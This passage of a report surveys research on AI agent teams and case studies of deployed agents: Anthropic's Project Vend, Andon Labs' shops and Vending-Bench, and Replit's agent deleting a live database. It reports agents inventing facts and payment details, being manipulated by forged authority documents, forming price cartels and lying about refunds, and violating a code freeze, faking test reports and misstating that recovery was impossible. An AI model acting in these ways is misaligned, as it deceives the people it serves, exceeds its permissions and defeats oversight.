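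The financial questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes and divide easily. In one example, a single agent investigating a merger searched the news, opened the companies' official filings and then followed one lead after another without covering any of them well. In a centralised team, one agent covered the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effects on operations. Each could start without the others' results, and the coordinator combined their findings at the end.

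PlanCraft tasks are short sequences of steps, each dependent on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did work that the task required. The team also had to use part of its budget on messages between agents.

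Part of the 70% loss probably comes from the limits on steps. An independent team averaged 11.4 turns per task, or about four for each agent, while a single agent averaged seven. An agent with four turns to finish a whole recipe may run out before it can make any coordination mistake. Centralised and hybrid teams had far more turns and still lost 50.3% and 39.1%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the step limits, though the exact size of the largest loss is doubtful.

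### Errors with and without a central check

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. This is probably because the coordinator in a centralised team reads each agent's work first and can reject a result that contradicts another. In an independent team, nobody compares the outputs, so a wrong figure from one agent goes straight into the final answer. In the run records, agents left out necessary earlier information 24.1% of the time in independent teams and 8.3% of the time in centralised teams.

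However, 17.2 does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. That would be impossible, because a single agent already failed more than half the tasks. The figure is an estimate, based on token use, of how much extra work failures of coordination caused. The ordinary comparison divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's:

A = (1 − team success rate) ÷ (1 − single-agent success rate)

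Kim and colleagues put this ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the first table give 1.18 (0.630 ÷ 0.534) for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. A central check seems to help, but mostly by undoing harm that a single agent would not have done.

More communication also creates new mistakes. Misread messages and conflicting assignments affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams. Hybrid teams took six times as many turns as a single agent and solved slightly fewer tasks.

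The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula, in which n is the number of agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The paper concludes from this that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. But in the paper's experiment with team size, teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash improved up to seven agents before they declined, so the limit is less firm than the formula suggests.

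### Falling returns above 45%

According to Kim and colleagues, teams bring little or no benefit on tasks that a single agent solves more than about 45% of the time. If a single agent succeeds on 90% of refunds, a team can raise the success rate by at most ten percentage points. But the team would have to exchange messages about every refund, including those the single agent would have got right, and each exchange could introduce a mistake.

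The 45% comes from an equation with 20 coefficients that predicts success rates from the model, the task and the structure. One coefficient, 0.040, is the benefit of adding agents, and another, 0.236, is how quickly that benefit shrinks as the single agent improves. The benefit reaches zero when the single agent scores 0.17 standard deviations above the single-agent average (0.040 ÷ 0.236), or about 45%.

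The true threshold could be much lower or higher, because the 95% confidence interval around the 0.040 used in this calculation runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Kim and colleagues call the falling returns their most robust finding, but the test they cite supports a different coefficient, which only links higher single-agent success to higher success in general. When they accounted for all the data coming from six benchmarks, the coefficient for falling returns was no longer significant (p = 0.105).

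The benchmark results only partly support the rule. On the two added benchmarks, it fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each result comes from 20 tasks and could be off by about 20 percentage points. Centralised teams did badly on command-line jobs, although single agents solved only 34.4% of them. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on office work, although single agents scored well above the threshold. A low single-agent score therefore leaves room for a team to help, but the task must also be one that the team can divide.

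### Predicting the best structure

The equation explains only 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations that Kim and colleagues left out when fitting it (R² = 0.373). Yet it identified the best of the five structures 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. It can do this with inaccurate predictions because it only has to rank the best structure first. For example, if it predicts 60% for a team and 50% for a single agent, and the real figures are 40% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high but the team is still the better choice.

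Measurements of how agents coordinate add almost nothing when predicting success rates. A simpler equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already reached an R² of 0.360.

The first version of the study, which tested 180 configurations on four benchmarks, looked stronger. Its R² was 0.513, and the coefficient for falling returns was −0.408, compared with −0.236 in the later version. It also reported an R² of 0.89 on benchmarks not used to fit the equation, whereas in the later version Kim and colleagues describe such predictions as a challenge. They first concluded that coordination greatly reduces performance on tasks with many tools. With six benchmarks, the estimated effect fell by more than two-thirds and is no longer significant under the stricter test. The 87% figure and the 45% threshold did not change.

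Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, with the web research tasks. It predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all three, with a 56% success rate. Hybrid teams reached only 39% to 44%, and with each model a centralised or decentralised team did better. The 87% applies to models and tasks like those used to build the equation. A shop's newer model and its own refund rules would fall outside that set, so the shop would have to run a single agent and a team on the same cases and compare the results.

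### How teams fail

The best-known classification of team failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They examined more than 1,600 records of runs by agent teams built with seven popular frameworks and given programming, mathematics and general tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarise the taxonomy as 14 failure modes in three groups.

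| Group | Typical problems | What it could look like in a refund team |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Ambiguous instructions, unclear roles, missing limits | Two agents each assume that the other verifies the customer |
| Misalignment between agents | Lost information, conflicting goals, different pictures of the situation | One agent approves an exchange while another issues the refund |
| Verification | Missing or superficial checks of the result | The coordinator closes the case without looking at the payment record |

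Cemri and colleagues traced 79% of the failures to instructions and coordination rather than to the limits of the models. Some of these failures could also happen with a single agent, which can receive vague instructions or skip a check. Only the misalignment group requires more than one agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite the study when they say that teams fail "in production" at rates of 41% to 87%, but those rates come from runs of the frameworks on test tasks. They are a poor estimate for products that companies have tested and released. The frameworks and models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are best treated as historical. The taxonomy is still useful as a list of things to look for in a failed run.

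### Silo-Bench and the cost of dividing information

Two studies from 2026 isolate the coordination cost by giving each agent only part of the information. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, split the data for 30 kinds of computing problem among teams of two to 100 agents. The agents could send messages or share files as they liked. For comparison, a single agent received all the data and answered without any communication. The relative coordination cost is the share of the single agent's success that the team loses:

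Relative coordination cost = 1 − (team success rate ÷ single-agent success rate)

If a single agent solves 80% of the problems and a team solves 52%, the team's relative loss is 1 − 0.52 ÷ 0.80, or 0.35, which means it solves 35% fewer problems than the single agent. A loss of 0 means the team does as well as the single agent, and a loss of 1 means it solves none of the problems.

In the easiest problems, the agents only need to collect partial results, for example to find the largest of many numbers. In the hardest, such as sorting a long list, any agent may need information from any other. This difference affected the results for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

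| Agents | Easy: single agent | Easy: team | Cost | Hard: single agent | Hard: team | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 0.15 | 80.0% | 41.0% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 93.3% | 65.0% | 0.30 | 73.3% | 22.0% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 0.33 | 60.0% | 9.0% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 63.3% | 48.0% | 0.24 | 43.3% | 7.0% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 0.46 | 26.7% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 1.00 |

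The single agent's results also get worse down the table, because Liu and colleagues increased the total amount of data with the size of the team. Comparing the team with the single agent is therefore more informative than looking at the team's success rate alone. On easy problems, teams of 100 succeeded about an eighth as often as teams of two, but most of that drop also appears in the single agent's results. The comparisons at the bottom of the table are less certain because they are based on very few successes.

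People often propose teams of agents as a way around the limit on how much text one model can process. In these tests, a single agent that read all the data did better than a team that divided it, even when there was enough data for 100 agents.

Liu and colleagues examined the records of about 300 runs to find out why. In 37.2% of them, agents submitted an answer before they had enough information. One agent in a team of 100 had heard from only 28 others when it answered 208 instead of 114. In 29.9% of runs the agents failed to agree, and in 28.6% they had all the data but calculated wrongly. A run could have more than one of these problems. The agents usually found a sensible way to organise themselves. When they had to find the largest number, for example, nearly all sent their results to one agent, a collector. But on the hardest problems, a self-appointed collector made things worse because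 it received more data than it could handle.

The test is stricter than most real uses because it scores the share of agents that submit the right answer, while a company usually needs only one correct answer from the team. Liu and colleagues tested only three open-weight models and excluded commercial ones because of the expense. The strongest of the three, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 61.2% in teams of two and 18.1% in teams of 100.

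### The collaboration tax and how to reduce it

Stronger models lose less when they work together, but most still lose something. In *The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues tested pairs of agents from 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 32 kinds of puzzle. They gave each agent half of the information, such as half of a maze, and let them exchange messages. The tax is the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of the pair. If the single agent scored 0.80 and the pair 0.52, the tax would be 0.28. Dividing that by the single agent's score gives 0.35, which is the measure used in Silo-Bench.

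On average, pairs scored about 28% lower than single agents, and the weakest models' scores fell by roughly half. Scores dropped most on mazes and other spatial puzzles, and least on puzzles about assigning things under constraints, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone.

A further test shows that the difficulty lies in the conversation between the agents. Sun and colleagues gave a single agent both halves as separate, partial descriptions, exactly as the pair would have received them, and it kept 93% to 99% of its score. Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to combine the descriptions.

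Sun and colleagues identified four steps at which the conversations broke down, and wrote one additional instruction for each.

| Failure | Example | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stating things without a source | An agent mixes up rows and columns and reports walls that don't exist | Say where each figure comes from, or mark it as assumed |
| Not asking | Two agents take turns announcing clues and never ask for the missing ones | Ask one specific question in the second message |
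| Not combining | Two agents agree on the first move through a maze and stop there | Write out the facts from both sides before proposing an answer |
| Not checking | An agent marks a square as a wall, plans a route through it and ends the conversation | Let the other agent work through the answer again before either one ends |

Together, the four instructions recovered 38.3% of the loss (95% confidence interval about 24% to 52%). The check at the end seems to have mattered most, because the other three recovered only 9.9% without it. The agents also needed fewer turns, 15.9 instead of 18.2, but wrote about 43% more text.

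The size of the improvement is uncertain. In their main results, Sun and colleagues report that the instructions raised the average score by 0.079. In an appendix, they report a rise from 0.402 to 0.439, which is less than half as much. The puzzles are artificial, and the experiments cover only pairs of agents.

Even so, the instructions take little effort to write and carry over easily to other work. In a refund team, the manager agent would say which order record a purchase date came from. The refund specialist would ask how the customer paid instead of assuming. Before anyone sent money, a second agent would check the amount by recalculating it, not just by agreeing with the first agent's figure.

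Weaker members also lower a team's performance. GPT-5 scored 0.93 alone and the small model GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. Together they scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which spoke first. Both scores are above the two models' average of 0.64, but a buyer who already had GPT-5 would have done better using it alone. This finding rests on three pairings, all with the same weak model. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams mixing strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

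### When a team is worth its cost

The experiments with divided information put teams at a disadvantage by design. They take problems that one agent can solve and split the information between two or more agents. But developers build teams for work that is too broad for one agent to cover well.

Research is the clearest example of work that a team can do better than a single agent. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several others that search at the same time. The financial questions in Kim and colleagues' study can be divided in the same way, and teams improved more on them than on any other benchmark. On web research, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in its best team, while GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and rose only to 48%.

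Kim and colleagues found that a centralised team used 3.1 times as many tokens per success as a single agent, and a hybrid team used five times as many. They also cite Anthropic's report that teams of agents consume 15 times more tokens, but they don't say what Anthropic compared them with. If the baseline was an ordinary chat, much of the increase would come from using an agent at all rather than from using several.

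Whether the extra cost is acceptable depends on the value of the result. If one agent's attempt at a financial question costs $0.50, a centralised team's attempt would cost about $1.55. The extra dollar is trivial when the answer saves an analyst half an hour and the team is nearly twice as likely to get it right. For a refund that an employee could process in two minutes, tripling the cost would take away much of the saving, and the evidence gives little reason to expect better results.

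In July 2026, developers used about 50 AI workflows in parallel to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. Porting suits this approach better than most programming does because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Developers can assign parts of it separately and run the same tests on both versions. We can't tell from the Bun port alone whether a single agent would have produced equally good code more slowly, but speed was probably the main gain. Teams did slightly worse than single agents on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to fix a single software fault. That work is much harder to divide because an agent has to find the cause before anyone can write the fix.

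The financial questions and the port differ from the failures in three ways. Each agent can finish its part without waiting for the others, each needs little information from the others, and someone can combine and check the parts with reasonable effort. PlanCraft doesn't meet the first condition because each step depends on the one before it. The hardest Silo-Bench problems don't meet the second because every agent needs data from all the others. Size alone doesn't make a task suitable for a team. Sorting a very long list, for example, is a large job, but its parts depend too much on one another.

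A team of agents is poorly suited to handling a single refund, because the steps have to follow a more or less fixed order and dividing them among specialists would mean passing on the same few facts at every handover. A shop with a thousand refunds doesn't need a team either. It can run many copies of one agent, each handling a different customer, and the copies don't need to communicate.

A second agent may still be useful for checking the first, as with the critic in the Remote Labor Index or the supervising agent in Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an agent that ran a small shop. For refunds, the checking agent should read the order and payment records itself, because it can't detect factual errors in the first agent's summary if that summary is all it sees.

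## A shop run by an agent in Anthropic's Project Vend

In most of the tests described so far, a run lasts minutes or hours and the next one starts from scratch, but an agent that runs a business has to work with the results of its earlier decisions. In early 2025 a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. In a second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop began to make a profit, but employees could still talk the agents into bad deals.

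Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave when they run businesses.

### The shop and the people behind it

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) prints part of the instructions for the agent, Claudius, with a placeholder instead of the actual starting balance. Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

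Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and change prices at the checkout. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesalers and also restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

Claudius needed the notes because a month of messages and orders is more text than the model can process at once. It had access to only part of its history at any time, so an old decision could be missing unless Claudius had written it down and looked it up again.

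### How the first shop lost money

Claudius did some of the work well. When an employee asked for the Dutch chocolate milk Chocomel, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It started taking pre-orders at a customer's suggestion, and it refused requests for harmful substances.

Anthropic charts the shop's net value over time but doesn't state a total. The steepest drop came from metal cubes that Claudius bought and then sold for less than it had paid. One employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius bought a lot of the cubes and quoted prices without checking what they cost.

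Claudius lost money more gradually through discounts. Employees talked it into giving out numerous discount codes, and it then let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On a drink that the shop buys for $2.40 and sells for $3, a 25% discount would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss.

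Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once. It also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get it for free.

The agent invented some of what it told customers. For a time, it asked them to pay into a Venmo account that didn't exist.

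The strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting with security, where it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After telling employees this, it went back to normal.

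Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended. The setup included some deception, such as an email tool that didn't send real emails, but nothing connects that to the invented Sarah.

### Missing tools and poor judgement

Anthropic thinks many of the mistakes came from the scaffold, which needed more careful instructions and easier-to-use business tools, though this explains some failures better than others.

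| Failure | What better tools could supply | What depended on the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The purchase price next to each item | Checking the cost before quoting a price |
| Repeated discounts | A record of customers and past decisions | Refusing a customer who asks nicely |
| Invented payment account | A tool that creates payment links | Not giving details it hadn't looked up |
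| Ignoring the $100 offer | Little, since it could already search the web | Recognising an obvious profit |
| Claiming to be a person | Unclear | Unclear |

Claudius restored the staff discount even though it already had the relevant fact and had agreed with the objection, so it didn't need a tool to supply that fact. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests.

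Andon Labs later saw the same weakness in newer models. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines, run by agents built on six different models, in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 and says no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

During a "Happy Hour" sale, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first recorded $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. When the customer told it to recalculate, it agreed to $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit, which Andon Labs counts as a loss of $49,000. During the same sale, the agent accepted a $1 order for a Tesla Cybertruck. It cancelled Happy Hour orders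 only after someone asked about the finances and it turned to Andon Labs for guidance.

The agent could see both the price and the credit, so better bookkeeping would not have prevented this. A fault in the scaffold did cause another incident. The software gave the agent customers' Slack names but no other identification, so people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to complete every purchase, so no order went out.

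### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a shop with different models, tools and instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what it had paid, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links for collecting money before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything without a person. The business also added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

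The shop started to make money, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic again gives charts instead of totals, and half-jokingly concedes that the shop could not yet reliably profit from even its most popular items.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to required procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius's instructions now required it to research the price and delivery time before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed similarly fixed the order of the main tasks. A procedure like this works even if the model still tends to accommodate customers, because the agent looks up the cost before promising anything.

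Anthropic also considers a second agent, Clothius, a success. Clothius designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, while Claudius handled food and drinks. Many of Clothius's products made a profit. Some of the tungsten cubes did too, although it helped that Andon Labs had bought a laser machine to engrave them in-house.

These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Better instructions reduced unwise discounts, but Anthropic's employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

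### Why the supervising agent added little

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. A 25% discount on a $4 item costs the shop $1, while a refund costs it the full $4. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

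Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Seymour's own figures also needed checking. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. In one incident that fits this explanation, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

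The two agents could also make each other's behavior worse. They sometimes chatted all night and drifted from business into messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs had reported a similar case in August, in which its staff were slow to handle some refunds and a supervising agent filled its records with messages about a payment "apocalypse" and created many pointless tasks.

Still, the shared model is only one possible reason. Anthropic didn't try a supervisor built on a different model, and stricter instructions later stopped some of Seymour's bad habits. The targets may also have contributed. Seymour's rules banned prices with a margin under 50%, but a refund or store credit leaves the listed price unchanged. Controlled comparisons of teams, such as those by Kim and colleagues, are better evidence on whether a supervisor helps.

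### Reporters as customers

Anthropic's employees kept finding weaknesses in Claudius during the second phase. After one employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another claimed that a whole department had voted on a name for the CEO agent, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the real CEO.

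Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the setup in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt, according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The *Journal* wrote that one reporter produced a PDF about the company's purpose and fake minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions.

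Whoever forged the minutes bypassed the supervisor without having to persuade it. An agent that reads claims about authority in the same chat as customers' requests can't reliably tell real instructions from fake ones. A refund agent could be fooled the same way if customers can upload a forged letter from head office. The shop should keep approval rights in its own software, where customers' messages can't change them.

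### Andon Labs' shop and café in 2026

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, snacks and games. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna interviewed and chose the staff, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

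The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna estimated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone is half of that. Many new shops lose money at first, so the loss is weak evidence about the agent. Stronger evidence comes from Luna's decisions to order too many kinds of scented candle and schedule too few people for the busy weekend. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) also reported a difference in hourly pay between men and women.

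By August, Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and someone had to remind it. A year earlier, Claudius had similarly resumed discounts days after announcing it would end them. The longer an agent runs, the more of its own rules it can lose track of, and a lapse can go unnoticed for weeks. In September, a reporter from the local news site SFGate visited the shop and found no customers, according to Slashdot.

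Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a favourable account after two weeks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs' description of the first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the café lost $6,000 while Mona ran on Google's Gemini, before Andon Labs switched to a GPT model.

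### The simulated business in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs had begun with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine. The individual tasks, such as ordering stock or setting a price, are simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average final bank balance across five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Agents start with $500, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would end the year with about $63,000.

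Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro just under $5,500. Claude Opus 5 later set a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the two figures may not be strictly comparable because TechRepublic describes the simulated year as competitive.

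Agents can score higher while behaving worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then found that Claude Fable 5 was again lying to suppliers about rival offers. In the competitive version, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Opus 5 did not falsely promise refunds, but it ignored complaints from customers who were owed them.

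Claudius gave too much away, whereas these agents cheated for profit. They run on newer models, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the simulation caused the difference. The scoring may contribute, because an agent that doesn't pay a refund ends with a higher balance, and the simulated customer can't take the complaint further. A real shop would reward the same behaviour if it judged its refund agent by how much money the agent kept.

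The simulation also leaves out much of what real customers did to Claudius. They asked for products that no designer would have put on a list, told one another which tricks worked, copied an employee's profile and forged documents. Simulated customers can demand a refund, but only in ways devised by the designers or generated by the model playing the customer. Newer simulations cover larger businesses, such as a supermarket or several online stores. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for vending businesses, points out that a final balance alone does little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed.

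Models may also act differently if they recognise a simulation. According to ZenML, Andon Labs therefore now copies the state of its real businesses into simulations, so it can replay real situations and compare how different models handle them.

### How much one shop can show

Project Vend had no control group. Nobody ran the same shop with a human manager, or with Sonnet 3.7 using the second phase's tools and procedures. The second comparison would have been especially useful because it would have shown whether the improvement required a better model. Anthropic makes the model, and Andon Labs is in the business of building and testing such systems. Both were open about embarrassing failures, but neither published financial accounts that would let an outsider check the profit.

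The customers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and people at Andon Labs' machines usually made several attempts a day. Customers in an ordinary office would probably have asked for fewer discounts and wouldn't have asked for tungsten, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would lose money elsewhere. But people will also look for weaknesses in a refund desk that is open to the public, and they have more to gain than the shop's customers did.

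The experiment is much better evidence that particular failures can happen, since a single case is enough to show that. A capable model sold goods below cost, and a supervising agent approved most of the concessions it was meant to limit. Perhaps the most useful example for a shop is Claudius's apparent acceptance of a correction. It wrote that the employee had made an excellent point about the staff discount, and anyone who read only that conversation would have thought the problem was solved. But the discounts came back days later, which would have shown up only in the sales records.

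## A production database deleted by Replit's coding agent

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly told him that nobody could recover the data. The agent could change live data directly, whereas in Anthropic's shop a person had to complete every purchase, which limited what Claudius could lose.

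Replit runs a browser-based service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes an app in plain language and an agent writes the code, tests it and helps put it online. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs.

### From the first prototype to the restored data

Lemkin had a working prototype within hours. Three and a half days into his next project, he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which collects his dated posts. The new app, for the SaaStr community, held profiles of executives and companies. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as a demo app with real data.

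Around 17 July, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up faults with invented data and false test reports. At some point it also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. He declared a "code and action freeze", and replit.md, a file of standing instructions, required the agent to show every proposed change first and make none without explicit permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze, though The Register connects them with the invented people.

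On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during the freeze. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent said it had deleted data on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It also told him that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he wrote that it had worked.

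SaaStr calls the recovery successful but doesn't say how many records were recovered. It says 100 hours were spent building the app before the deletion, while Heise reports that 100 hours of work were lost. SaaStr's version is more plausible, since the data was recovered.

On 20 July the agent broke the freeze again, seconds after Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce one in apps like Replit. The same day, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

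### What rests on the agent's own statements

Masad confirmed that an agent working on the development version had deleted data from the production database, which serves an app's real users. Most of the other details come from the agent's messages, which Lemkin published as screenshots. The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

The agent named the command it had run, `npm run db:push`. Developers normally use this kind of command to make a database's structure match the one described in the code, and it can delete tables and their contents. The agent may well have reported the command correctly, since a scaffold usually records commands.

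The agent's explanation of why it ran the command, that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty, is much weaker evidence. If the database was already empty, the command can't have emptied it, so either the agent misread an earlier query result or something else had already removed the data. Lemkin had also asked it a leading question, whether it had deleted everything without permission during a freeze. A language model can produce a fluent confession to fit such a question, just as it can produce a false test report.

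### One database for testing and for live data

The preview, the tests and the live app all used the same database, and SaaStr says it had never considered that they might. With separate databases, the command would have destroyed only test data.

Replit began introducing this separation within days. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, it can read live data through a read-only copy.

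The agent's changes can still reach live data. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies any structural changes the agent has made in the development database to the production database. If the agent has removed a column, publishing also removes it from the live data once the user approves. Some older apps also kept sharing a database with the apps they were copied from, until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026.

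Users can also undo the separation. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user found the separation annoying and asked how to return to the old arrangement. Another suggested connecting the live app to the development database.

### An instruction in place of a permission

An instruction is text that the model receives along with the rest of its history. It makes some actions less likely, but the model can still attempt them. Permissions are enforced outside the model. If the agent's database account is read-only, the database rejects any deletion the agent attempts.

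Lemkin's freeze consisted only of instructions to the agent. Repeating them in capitals may have made a violation less likely, but the agent kept the same access to the database. A read-only database account would have stopped the deletion, and a lock on code changes would have enforced the rest of the freeze.

The difference would matter for a refund agent too. An instruction never to refund more than $100 would probably prevent most larger refunds. A payment service that rejects anything above $100 would prevent all of them, including any the model requests because it misread an order or believed a forged letter. But it would still allow ten $100 refunds to the same customer unless the shop also limited the total.

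Replit responded to the freeze problem with Plan Mode, which it launched in September 2025. In this mode, the agent can read the project and propose changes, but the software prevents it from changing code or starting a build, according to Paul's *Replit launches Plan Mode for AI-assisted planning without code changes*. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Plan Mode restricts the agent only while it is switched on, whereas a freeze should also hold when someone resumes building.

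One of Replit's help pages describes a switch that turns Plan Mode on and off. But another says that users can ask for a plan without a separate mode, and should say explicitly if they don't want the agent to carry it out. Under the second arrangement, "don't build this yet" is again only an instruction, although the agent still can't modify the production database.

### No confirmation before the deletion

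Replit's software carried out the command without asking Lemkin. A confirmation step would have held it until he approved.

Whether that would have helped depends on what the software showed him. Nothing in `npm run db:push` indicates deletion, and a user who builds apps by describing them may not know what the command does. A useful confirmation request would have warned him that it was about to delete about 2,400 live records. People may still not read such requests carefully, which is also a problem when they review an agent's code.

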